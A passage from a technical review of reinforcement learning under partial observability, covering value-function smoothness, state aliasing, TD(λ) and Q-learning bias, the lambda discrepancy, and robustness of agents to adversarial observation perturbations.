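With $\sigma = 0.05$, the best estimate has a steepest slope of 1.8, a hundredth of the 180 that the noiseless trace requires. But the estimate is nearly useless, since it stays within 0.1 of zero for most readings. A best estimate can therefore be smooth because the input contains little information about the value.

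The value function can be made smooth by measuring the distance between states differently. Le Lan and colleagues study the bisimulation metric, which counts two states as close only if the same actions lead to similar rewards and similar next states. Under this metric, the optimal action-values always have Lipschitz constant 1. With two moves left, the green and red states are 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 apart, exactly the difference between their values. Near aliasing occurs when the distance between inputs is tiny compared with a distance of this kind. But the network still receives pixels and has to learn to amplify the small differences between them. Le Lan and colleagues leave partially observable systems to future work and note that few researchers have tried to define proper metrics for them.

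### Smooth in the belief, steep in the observation

If an agent tracks a belief state, its value function can be defined over beliefs, and that function changes fairly gradually as the belief changes. Hidden state therefore does not make every value function steep.

Add a choice to the corridor: with two moves left, the agent may also leave for a reward of 0. Let $p$ be its probability that the light was green. Walking on is worth $0.9p - 0.9(1-p) = 1.8p - 0.9$, so the optimal value is

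$$V(p) = \max(0,\; 1.8p - 0.9)$$

This function is flat up to $p = 0.5$ and then rises in a straight line to 0.9.

The same shape appears in general. A plan is a complete rule for what to do after each possible sequence of observations. Its expected value is the average of its values in the individual states, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The optimal value is the maximum over all plans, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. With finitely many steps, actions and observations, there are finitely many plans, so the function is also piecewise linear. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) proved this and illustrated it with a machine maintenance problem. With an infinite horizon, the function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

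Convexity means that information never lowers the expected value. An agent that knows the colour walks on after green and leaves after red, which gives it 0.45 on average, compared with 0 for an agent whose belief stays at $p = 0.5$.

The optimal value is Lipschitz in the belief too. If no reward exceeds $R$ in size, no plan is worth more than $R/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. This bound is a Lipschitz constant when the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (Molloy, 2026) extends the result to problems where the reward depends on the belief itself, such as rewarding an agent for reducing its uncertainty. Earlier Lipschitz constants for these problems covered infinite horizons only for discount factors below 0.5, while Molloy's are finite for every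 discount factor below 1.

The steepness comes from the previous step, where an observation changes the belief. Suppose a certain pixel is 1% brighter in 99% of green runs and in 1% of red runs. An agent that starts at $p = 0.5$ moves to 0.99 if it sees the brighter pixel and to 0.01 if it doesn't. The two images are 0.01 apart, but the optimal values after seeing them are 0.88 and 0. $L$ is therefore about 88 for the value as a function of the image, but at most 1.8 for the value as a function of $p$.

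A rare observation can turn a small difference between two prior beliefs into a large one, because Bayes' rule divides by the observation's probability. This doesn't make the value function steep in the prior belief, because the Bellman equation for beliefs multiplies the value of each new belief by that same probability. Molloy's proof cancels the two factors by extending the value function to beliefs that don't sum to 1.

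A network that estimates values from a frame stack has to learn to map images to something like a belief about the hidden state, and that belief to a value. When only a faint detail reveals which hidden state the agent is in, a small change in the images can change the belief sharply, even if the value varies smoothly with the belief.

### Jumps without any hidden state

A value function can be steep even when no relevant state is hidden. In Pong, a ball may be about to reach the paddle's edge when it is too late for the agent to move. If the ball clips the edge, play continues, and if it passes one pixel further out, the agent loses a point. The stack shows the ball, the paddle and their motion, so nothing relevant is hidden, but the value still changes a lot over a tiny distance.

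Bukharin and colleagues discuss a similar case, the spacecraft simulation Lunar Lander, where rewards are smooth in flight but landing or crashing brings a one-time reward or penalty. They call such environments partly smooth, because the end states are a vanishingly small fraction of all states, and expect the optimal policy to be locally smooth in most places. However, the Bellman equation carries a jump in the final reward back to earlier states wherever the outcome is already settled, which in a deterministic game can be many steps before the reward arrives.

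Sparse rewards alone need not make the value function jump. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies tasks with a very sparse objective, the probability of reaching a goal. It argues that the value is still Lipschitz if the transition probabilities change smoothly in total variation. Suppose a lander comes down at its aiming point plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and succeeds if it lands to the right of a line. The probability of success changes with the aiming point at a rate of at most $0.4/\sigma$. This bound is 4 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 400 for $\sigma = 0.001$, and without noise the probability jumps at the line. Atari games without sticky actions are deterministic, so they have no noise to smooth out sharp thresholds.

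The argument in *Anytime Guarantees* also requires nearby states to have similar available actions. If a door opens only for a player who holds a key, the value can jump when the player picks up the key, even if the screen shows the key.

Memory helps only when the cause is hidden state. If the agent kept the first frame of the corridor, and the green and red versions of that frame were 1 apart, the required $L$ would fall from 180 to about 1.8. No amount of history would lower $L$ in this way for the ball at the paddle's edge. To tell the causes apart, an experimenter could look for nearly identical stacks with very different returns under the same policy, and check whether earlier frames or the emulator's memory separate them more clearly.

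### What the cited source says about smoothness

The 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, which Thodoroff and colleagues cite for their claim, doesn't discuss smoothness. Its observations are labels from a finite set with no distance defined between them, so there is no Lipschitz constant to estimate. Its examples use exact aliasing.

What Singh and colleagues do prove is that confusing just two states can cost an arbitrarily large amount of reward. (They also analyse what standard learning algorithms converge to.) Their example has two states, one observation and two actions. In each state a different action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns $-R$ and leaves it where it is. An agent that sees the state earns $R$ at every step, for a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. A deterministic memoryless policy always takes the same action, so at best it earns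 $R$ once and $-R$ ever after. The loss is

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \left(R - \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 10 and −8, a loss of 18, and the loss grows without bound as $R$ increases. The example is good evidence that aliasing can greatly reduce returns, but the loss doesn't come from a steep value function, because with only one observation, any value function over observations is constant.

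Thodoroff and colleagues mention an experiment on noisy states alongside their claim, but it doesn't fill this gap either. An agent wanders along a line, receives its position plus Gaussian noise, and earns a reward equal to its next position. The true value changes gradually with position, and the best estimate from a noisy reading averages that value over plausible positions, which tends to flatten it further. The experiment therefore tests robustness to noise only where the value function is smooth.

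The 2018 claim is still correct about what can happen, because near aliasing requires a steep value function, as the corridor arithmetic shows. But that argument needs a distance between observations, which the cited paper lacks. Neither paper measures how often Atari frame stacks are nearly aliased.

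## What does a learning algorithm do with aliased states?

When two states give exactly the same input, the best estimate for that input is an average of their values. A learning algorithm can get this average right and still learn wrong values for other inputs, including inputs that identify the state perfectly.

### An error that spreads backwards

Suppose each episode begins in state A or state B with equal probability, and the agent can tell the two apart. It then sees the same input X whether it began in A or B. The episode ends with a reward of 1 if it began in A and 0 if it began in B. There are no other rewards and no choices, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

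The true values of A and B are 0.9 and 0. The two hidden states behind X have values 1 and 0, so the best estimate for X is 0.5.

Monte Carlo learning averages the returns that followed each input, so it learns the correct values for A, B and X. One-step bootstrapping, or TD(0), also learns 0.5 for X. But its target for both A and B is $0.9 \times V(X) = 0.45$, so it learns the same value for both, even with a separate table entry for each input and unlimited data.

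For values of λ in between, the λ-target gives

$$V(A) = 0.9\,\big((1-\lambda)\,0.5 + \lambda \times 1\big) = 0.45 + 0.45\lambda$$
$$V(B) = 0.9\,\big((1-\lambda)\,0.5 + \lambda \times 0\big) = 0.45 - 0.45\lambda$$

TD(0) learns the wrong values for A and B, which are not aliased, while X gets the best value that any function of the input could give it. If the agent could choose between A and B at the start, it would be indifferent between them, even though one route is worth 0.9 and the other is worth 0.

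A frame stack that still contains the first frame fixes this, because X after A then differs from X after B. The problem returns once that frame drops out of the stack. With $n$ aliased inputs in a row, a fraction $\lambda^n$ of the true difference between A and B remains in the learned values. At λ = 0.95, that is 36% after 20 steps and 5% after 60 steps (four seconds of Atari play at 15 decisions a second). At λ = 0.99, it is still 55% after 60 steps.

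Singh and colleagues give a similar six-state example, taken from Richard Sutton. Two observations lead to the same aliased observation, but only one of them reliably leads to a reward of 2 a step later. TD(0) gives the two observations equal values. TD(λ) with any λ above 0 ranks them correctly, but only λ = 1, which is Monte Carlo learning, gets their values right.

### What TD(0) and Q-learning converge to

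Singh and colleagues proved that, under a fixed policy and the usual kind of conditions on the learning rate, TD(0) converges to the solution of

$$V(X) = \sum_s P^\pi(s\mid X)\Big[R^\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{X'} P^\pi(s,X')\,V(X')\Big]$$

where $P^\pi(s,X')$ is the probability of observing $X'$ next when the hidden state is $s$. The best estimate averages the true values of the hidden states once. This formula averages over hidden states again at every step. After the agent moves from A to X, the formula treats the episode as equally likely to have started in B.

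The value that TD(0) learns need not lie between the true values. The slides *Asymmetric Observability* give a variant of a standard test problem in which two observations have values $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which are 9 and 8.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The bootstrapped solution is 4.5 for both. According to a footnote on the slide, these value functions need a more careful definition.

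With aliased states, the action-values learned by Q-learning, the rule behind the deep Q-network, depend on how the agent explores. Exploration changes the mix of hidden states behind each observation, which changes the learned values. In an MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

The two-state example from the previous section, with rewards of 1 and −1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, shows how large this effect can be. The action "up" is correct in the first state, and "down" is correct in the second. A wrong action leaves the agent in the same state.

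An agent that explores by pressing "up" 80% of the time spends 80% of its time in the second state. "Down" is therefore usually right and earns 0.6 on average, while "up" earns −0.6. Q-learning then converges to 6 for "down" and 4.8 for "up". But an agent that follows these values always presses "down", and its return is −8 at best. If it had explored mostly with "down", Q-learning would have given "up" the higher value.

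The convergence theorem covers only a fixed exploration policy. A deep Q-network explores less as training goes on and acts on its own estimates, so the mix of hidden states keeps changing. Singh and colleagues conjecture that Q-learning does not, in general, find even the best deterministic memoryless policy.

### When it helps to act at random

In an MDP, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so an agent has no need to randomise once it has finished exploring. Singh and colleagues show that this fails under aliasing. These are the returns in the two-state example:

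| Policy | What the agent needs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The right action in each state | To see the state | 10 |
| "Up" and "down" in turn | To remember its last action | 8 or 10, depending on the start |
| "Up" or "down" with equal probability | Nothing | 0 |
| Always the same action | Nothing | −8 or −10, depending on the start |

Random choice beats every deterministic memoryless policy here because the aliased states need different actions and the wrong action leaves the agent stuck. As the rewards are scaled up, this advantage grows without limit, but so does the gap between random choice and an agent that sees the state. Randomising therefore only partly makes up for the missing information, whereas an agent that remembers its last action does nearly as well as one that sees the state. Randomising gains nothing if the aliased states all need the same action.

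Aliasing also makes it harder to define the best policy. In an MDP, one policy maximises the value of every state. Singh and colleagues construct an example where the agent has a choice in only one state. That state is not aliased, but it leads to two states that are. Making one action more likely there raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another, partly because it changes the mix of hidden states behind the aliased observation. They recommend judging memoryless policies by average reward per step. Apart from a constant factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, this is the same as the average of the observations' discounted values, weighted by how often the agent visits each one.

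### Raising λ in small problems

Four years later, Loch and Singh (1998) argued in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* that people had read too much into these negative results, because the results describe worst cases and concern algorithms that bootstrap over one step.

They tested Sarsa(λ), which bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. It keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent observations and actions, so each temporal-difference error corrects many earlier estimates at once. The trace fades by a factor of γλ per step, which has much the same effect as the λ-targets above.

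In a grid world where the agent sees only its eight neighbouring squares, Sarsa(λ) found a memoryless policy that reaches the goal from every one of the 46 starting squares, taking 416 steps in total across them. An agent that sees its position needs 404. In a smaller maze, Loch and Singh evaluated all 4,096 memoryless policies and confirmed that Sarsa(λ) had found the best one.

The best memoryless policy in this maze earned a reward of only 0.024 per step. Learning had already found that policy, so only memory could improve the result. Adding the previous observation to the input raised the reward to 0.1124, close to the 0.12 earned by a method that tracks beliefs. Adding a third observation made no difference.

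The best λ was between 0.8 and 0.975 on all of their problems. They found it "a bit surprising" that Monte Carlo learning did not do better, since Singh and colleagues had recommended it for hidden state. A likely reason is that a higher λ reduces the bias but makes the target noisier.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Natural Actor-Critic for POMDPs* (2022) describes the same trade-off for actor-critic learning. It replaces one-step targets with targets that add up $m$ observed rewards before bootstrapping. Its bound on the critic's error has a separate term for aliasing, which does not appear in MDPs. A larger $m$ reduces this error but requires more samples.

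### Detecting aliasing from disagreement

If the input has the Markov property, every λ leads to the same values. A disagreement between two settings of λ is therefore a sign of hidden state. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, turn this into a measure. They estimate the action-values of one policy with two settings, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and take the root-mean-square difference:

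$$\Lambda = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Q^{\lambda_1}(x,a) - Q^{\lambda_2}(x,a))^2\big]\Big)^{1/2}$$

The average is over the inputs and actions that occur under the policy, so the agent doesn't need to know the hidden states. In the A/B/X example, the estimates for λ = 0 and λ = 1 differ by 0.45 at A and B and agree at X. Since half of all visits are to X, Λ is 0.32. The estimates differ at A and B even though X is the aliased input, so the agent can tell from the disagreement that some input is aliased, but not which one.

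When each observation comes from only one hidden state, Λ is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues also prove that if Λ is non-zero for at least one policy, it is non-zero for almost all of them. In the two-state example, the policy that presses "up" half the time is one of the rare exceptions, because both settings of λ give both actions a value of 0. If the agent presses "up" 80% of the time, the value of "down" is −2.64 with λ = 0 and −1.78 with λ = 1.

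In some environments, though, Λ is zero for every policy despite the aliasing. In the paper's example, Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in sequence, and the right action at the next junction depends on whether they belong to the same family. One colour alone carries no information about which action will be rewarded, so every observation has an expected return of zero whatever λ is. Allen and colleagues argue that such cases are rare. Adding one bit of randomly chosen memory almost always made Λ nonzero.

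An agent can also learn a memory by reducing the same measure, Λ. In small problems, Allen and colleagues adjusted a memory function to reduce Λ and then trained a policy that used it, which raised the return. For larger problems, they gave a recurrent PPO agent two value estimates with different λ and added the squared difference between them to its training loss as a penalty. Over 30 runs on each of four tasks, including Battleship and a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, this agent did better than the same agent without the penalty. Adding the second value estimate without the penalty did not help, as that version never performed best in their search over settings.

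The theorems apply to exact values after learning has converged. In a network that is still training, two estimates can also differ because one was learned faster. A network that can't represent the true values may also produce different estimates for different λ, even when nothing is hidden. An experimenter using Λ to test Atari frame stacks would need a control, such as the same network with the emulator's memory as its input.

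### A task with an exact solution

Bias in the critic may or may not matter much for the final policy. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, measures its effect in a task simple enough to solve exactly. The agent has to keep a number $v$ near zero by applying a control $u$, while a hidden push $z$ also moves $v$:

$$dv = (z + u)\,dt, \qquad dz = (-z - 0.3\,v)\,dt + \text{noise}$$

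The agent reads $v$ and sets $u$ every 0.05 units of time. The push has a variance of about 0.3 and mostly fades within one unit of time, or 20 steps. The penalty per unit of time is $v^2 + u^2$, so the agent should keep $v$ small without making $u$ too large. Each step of delay discounts a future penalty by only 0.25%.

The agent uses a memoryless policy, $u = -kv$, where $k$ is the gain, and adds random exploration during training. The best gain, 1.649, gives an average cost of 0.2196. The best possible controller, which estimates $z$ from past observations, has a cost of 0.1989. Restricting the agent to memoryless policies therefore raises the cost by 10.4%, an increase Gözel calls the policy-class gap.

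The learner is an actor-critic agent. Its critic uses TD(0) to estimate the future cost as the sum of a constant, a linear term and $\theta v^2$. The true value function is also quadratic, so this form does not limit the critic. At the best gain, the best estimate from $v$ alone has a curvature $\theta$ of 1.11, but the critic learns 16.7.

To see why, consider what happens to a large $v$. At the best gain, the control removes 8.2% of it per step. But $v$ is usually large because $z$ has been pushing it outwards, and $z$ is still pushing. The two effects nearly cancel. They have to, because the spread of $v$ stays constant in the long run. Writing $\Delta$ for the change in $v$ over one step, this requires

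$$\mathbb{E}[v\,\Delta] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

and the right-hand side is tiny when steps are short. Solving the model's equations at the best gain shows that a large $v$ shrinks by only about 0.4% per step on average.

Bootstrapping applies this 0.4% again at every step, as if the push never faded, and so predicts that about 65% of a displacement will remain after 100 steps. The push actually fades and the control takes over, so less than 1% remains. Because the critic has no term for $z$, it can fit the cost of this slow predicted decay only by making the parabola steeper.

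Aliasing can therefore make the learned value function much steeper than the best estimate, whereas in the A/B/X example it erased a difference that should have been there. So we can't infer how smooth the best estimate is from the smoothness of a trained network's value function.

One of Gözel's formulas needs a correction. It includes only exploration noise as a cause of the slow apparent decay, and the paper presents it as exact for any step length. The formula works at high gain, but at the best gain the leftover difference between the push and the control contributes slightly more than the noise does. The formula would give a curvature near 29, while a direct calculation from the model agrees with the reported 16.7.

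### How far the policy drifts

The actor's update balances the penalty for stronger control against the predicted benefit of a smaller $v$. With a curvature of 16.7, that predicted benefit is very large, so the actor raises the gain. The expected update reaches zero only at a gain of 24.79, fifteen times the best gain. If the critic receives the full state instead, the expected update is zero at a gain of 1.649. This is consistent with *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), which finds that learning is less sensitive to aliasing when only the actor works from partial information.

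At a gain of 24.79, the control cancels the hidden push almost completely, which keeps $v$ close to zero, but the control effort term alone is nearly as large as the variance of the push. The total is 0.2964, 35% above the best memoryless policy. Gözel calls this excess the learning gap. It is more than three times the policy-class gap, even though the agent could have represented the better policy.

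For short steps of length $h$, the gain at which the update vanishes is close to $\chi/h$, where $\chi$ solves

$$w\,\chi^2\,(w + 2 - \chi) = (2-\chi)^2$$

and $w$ is the variance of the exploration noise divided by the variance of the push. Here $w = 0.3$ and $\chi = 1.29$, which gives a gain of 25.8. Halving the step length doubles the gain, and more exploration lowers it. The formula assumes Gaussian disturbances. With five kinds of disturbance that had the same correlations over time but different distributions, the resting gain ranged from 8.75 to 29.88. The cost stayed within 7% of 0.3 in every case.

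These results concern the average update. Gözel also ran the actual algorithm six times from the best gain. All six runs drifted away from it and reached a gain of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps, while the averaged equations predicted 6.0. There is no proof that the algorithm ever reaches 24.79.

Raising λ removes almost all of the learning gap. The lookahead in the table is roughly the number of steps of observed costs that the target includes before using the critic's estimate.

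| λ | Lookahead in steps | Cost where the average update vanishes | Excess over the best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 54 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 80 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 286 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

The excess barely changes up to λ = 0.95, and most of the drop comes between 0.98 and 0.99. Half of the excess is gone at λ = 0.9854, where the lookahead is about three times as long as the push takes to fade. Across other step lengths and fading rates, the lookahead at the halfway point was between 1.9 and 3.4 times the fading time.

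So no single λ is safe for every task. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess is 29.6% in the standard task but 3.9% if the push fades twice as fast. The A/B/X example also depends on the task, because the surviving fraction $\lambda^n$ falls as the number of aliased steps grows.

### Does a frame stack help?

Gözel then trained PPO agents with neural networks on the same task. Some received only the current $v$, and others received a stack of the last 32 values, which covers 1.6 times the period over which the push fades. Each setting had five random seeds and ten million training steps. The table gives median costs without exploration noise, next to the exact solution for a memoryless agent.

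| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, current observation only | 0.3175 | 0.2338 |
| PPO, 32 stacked observations | 0.3165 | 0.2265 |
| Exact memoryless solution | 0.2921 | 0.2229 |

Adding the stack made almost no difference, but changing λ made a large one. No run, with or without the stack, beat the best memoryless cost of 0.2196, even though a stacked agent had enough information to do so. The same PPO code found the optimum when given the full state, so the stacked agents were apparently not using their history well.

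The stack may have been harder to use than its length suggests, because it held past observations but no past controls. During training, those controls included random exploration noise, so to infer the push from changes in $v$, the network had to separate the push's effect from that of noise that wasn't in its input.

An earlier draft of the paper attributed the failure at λ = 0.9 to exploration noise fading late in training. Gözel wrote down a prediction that the agents would keep the low-cost policy if the noise were held fixed, then tested it. None of the five seeds did, compared with four of five at λ = 0.99. Outsiders can't confirm that the prediction came first, because the public code is a single snapshot, but the timing matters little since the prediction failed. In three of the five failed runs, the gain rose and then collapsed towards zero, which the theory does not explain.

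The result on frame stacks is less certain than the result on λ. Gözel ran an earlier implementation of PPO for four million steps at λ = 0.9, and in those runs agents with frame stacks did reach the best memoryless cost. The two implementations differ in network initialisation, optimiser settings and observation scaling, and Gözel has not determined which of these differences matters.

The paper is a single-author preprint, and its experiments cover one small family of tasks and one learning algorithm. Gözel did not test recurrent networks and does not claim that memory is useless in general. Memory also cannot help much in this task once λ is high enough, since even perfect use of the past could lower the cost only from 0.2196 to 0.1989. It helped much more in Loch and Singh's small maze, where a single extra observation raised the reward nearly fivefold.

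## Why do small input changes break trained agents, and does a smoother network help?

Gözel's critic learned a value function about fifteen times too steep even though its observations were exact. When the observations are slightly wrong, a steep network can make the agent choose the wrong action. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary deep Q-network that won Pong by the maximum score, 21 to 0. When a search algorithm changed each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, the agent lost every point.

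This is an example of brittleness, a large loss of performance after a small change in the agent's input or environment. It can have at least three causes:

- The network is steeper than the function it should represent. Its output then jumps between inputs whose true values and best actions are nearly the same.
- The optimal policy is itself fragile. An agent that takes a short cut along a cliff edge does well if it knows its position exactly, but a small error can send it over the edge. This can happen without any neural network.
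- The inputs are aliased or nearly aliased. Either a tiny difference between two images separates states that need different actions, or the images are identical and the agent has to guess.

Making the network smoother keeps its output from changing more sharply with the input than the task requires. It doesn't add room for error in a task that has little, such as walking a narrow path along a cliff, and it can erase a small difference between inputs that the agent needs.

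### Acting on false observations

Zhang and colleagues model the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). When the environment is in state $s$, an adversary picks the input $\hat s$ that the agent sees from an allowed set $B(s)$, which usually contains everything within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $s$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the environment still transitions from $s$.

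The worst-case value of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big]$$

The agent chooses its action from the perturbed state $\hat s$, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state $s$. For a fixed policy, finding the worst perturbations means solving an ordinary MDP in which the adversary chooses the perturbations and receives the negative of the agent's reward.

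Finding the best policy is harder. One example in the paper has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move", and moving leads from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Moving earns a reward of 1 in state 1, staying earns 1 in states 2 and 3, and everything else earns 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one.

| Policy | Value in state 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
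|---|---|---|---|
| Move in 1, stay in 2 and 3, with true observations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, worst-case observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No memoryless policy is best in every state. Such a policy would need a worst-case value of 100 in states 2 and 3, where the adversary can show it any observation. To get that value, it would have to stay whatever it observes, so it would also stay in state 1. But staying there earns nothing, while choosing at random gives a value of 50.

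Singh and colleagues found the same conflict between states under aliasing. The cause is the same here, because an adversary that always shows the agent state 1 makes all three states aliased.

The negative result applies only when the policy must be best in every state. If the agent only has to maximise its average worst-case value over a given distribution of starting states, a finite problem always has a best memoryless policy. If each starting state is equally likely, always staying is worth 66.7 on average and choosing at random is worth 50.

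An agent with memory can nearly solve the example if it sees its rewards. It can stay once, and if it earns nothing, it knows it is in state 1, so it should move and then stay for good. This gives values of 99, 100 and 100, whatever the adversary shows.

### A fragile agent without a neural network

An SA-MDP differs from a POMDP because its adversary picks the worst inputs for whatever policy the agent adopts, whereas a POMDP's observation probabilities do not depend on the policy. In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that the agent faces a POMDP once the adversary's rule is fixed. If the adversary shows $\hat s$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(\hat s\mid s)$, these are the POMDP's observation probabilities. The best policy then generally needs memory.

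They illustrated this with an agent on a grid of squares. A target square gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while trap squares give −1. The agent keeps a separate table entry for every square, so it has no approximation error, and with true observations it reaches the target easily.

The adversary may report any of the four squares next to the agent's true position. Under the worst perturbations, the agent runs into a trap again and again, and its undiscounted total reward falls without limit. (With their discount factor of 0.9, the discounted value cannot fall below −10.)

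This experiment shows that an optimal policy can itself be fragile, because it uses no neural network that could be too steep and hides nothing from the agent until the adversary interferes. However, a shift of one square is a large error on a small grid, so the result doesn't show that fragile policies explain failures after pixel changes of 1/255. For Atari, the 2021 paper identifies the network as the likely main source of weakness.

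To test the value of memory, Zhang and colleagues held the adversary fixed and gave the resulting POMDP to a solver. The solver produced a controller with eight memory states, which earned a nearly perfect reward under the same perturbations that had trapped the memoryless agent. A new adversary that adapted to this controller might still find weaknesses in it.

For simulated robots, they used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, because exact solvers cannot handle large problems. They trained PPO agents and adversaries in turn, each against the current version of the other. They then tested each agent under six types of perturbation and recorded its lowest average reward. For each method, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

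| Task | Smoothness penalty only | Adversary in training, no memory | Adversary in training, LSTM | LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The LSTM beat the memoryless network on all four tasks when both were trained with an adversary. On HalfCheetah, the difference was small compared with the variation between episodes, whose standard deviation was 2,097 for the memoryless agent and 1,488 for the LSTM. An LSTM trained without an adversary was little better than the ordinary agent on three tasks and worse on HalfCheetah, where it scored −886 and the ordinary agent scored −660.

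These results fit the idea that false observations create hidden state, which memory can partly recover. They don't isolate the effect of memory, because an LSTM differs from a memoryless network in other ways too, and damaging perturbations may be harder to find for an LSTM. In Ant, adding the smoothness penalty to the LSTM raised the reward from 716 to 3,765, so the network's sensitivity to small input changes was probably a bigger problem there than a lack of memory.

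### When the optimal policy is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under worst-case perturbations, provided that no perturbation changes which action is optimal. Formally, the adversary may only use inputs from

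$$B^*(s)=\{\hat s\in B(s):\ \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\}$$

where $Q^*$ gives the optimal action-values. In a 2024 conference version, they made a consistency assumption to the same effect.

The result follows from this restriction. An agent following the optimal policy takes the same action for $\hat s$ as for $s$, so the adversary cannot affect its behaviour, and no policy can do better than the unperturbed optimum.

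The restriction rules out every perturbation that made the earlier examples difficult. In the three-state problem, the adversary could only swap states 2 and 3, and staying is the right action in both. On the grid, it could no longer report a neighbouring square that needs a different move. The restriction also excludes nearly aliased states that need different actions. The theorem does not cover exactly aliased states, because it assumes that the unperturbed input is the state.

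The two groups disagree only about how often the excluded states matter. Li and colleagues prove that all of these states lie within $\epsilon$ of a tie between actions or of a jump in the optimal action-values, and they estimate that in complex tasks these states fill a volume of about $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions.

That estimate is right if the ties and jumps are isolated points. But if a surface separates the inputs where "up" is best from those where "down" is best, the inputs within $\epsilon$ of it fill a volume proportional to $\epsilon$, which is much larger than the estimate. Even if that volume is small, inputs in it can still come up often in play. For example, when a Pong paddle has lined up with the ball, the input is right at the boundary between the two actions.

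Near a tie, though, a wrong action costs little. Suppose the optimal action-values are Lipschitz with constant $L$ and the adversary moves the input by at most $\epsilon$. The action that is best at $\hat s$ can then be at most $2L\epsilon$ worse than the best action at $s$. Adding up these losses over time gives a total of at most

$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 1/255$ and $L = 1$, the limit is 0.78, while values can reach 100 if rewards are at most 1. With $L = 180$, the slope that the faint trace in the corridor required, the limit is 141, which exceeds the largest possible value and so guarantees nothing. The optimal policy can therefore be seriously fragile only where the optimal action-values are steep, whether from near aliasing or from a sharp threshold such as the paddle's edge.

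### Penalties for steepness

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues also gives a limit on the damage, and this one depends on the policy instead of the action-values. The largest loss under worst-case perturbations is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\ \max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. With two actions, $D_{TV}$ is the difference in the probability of taking either one.

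The bound is very loose. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it multiplies the change in action probabilities by $19{,}802R_{\max}$, but the loss can never exceed $200R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if that change is less than about 1%. Still, it suggests adding a training penalty on how much the policy changes between nearby inputs.

For PPO agents with continuous actions, the network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ and the agent adds Gaussian noise with covariance matrix $C$. The penalty is

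$$\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top C^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

For a deep Q-network, only the order of the action-values matters. If $a^*$ is the network's preferred action at the true input $s$, the penalty is

$$\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}$$

The loss term falls as $a^*$ increases its lead over the other actions on every allowed input, and stops falling once the lead reaches a small margin $c$. Training can approximate the inner maximum by searching for a bad input, or use an upper bound that covers the whole allowed set. The upper bound can also prove that no allowed perturbation would change a particular decision.

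Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, developed similar penalties, mainly so that agents would need less data. One version acts on the policy and another on the action-values:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D\big(\pi(s),\pi(\hat s)\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\hat s,a)\big)^2$$

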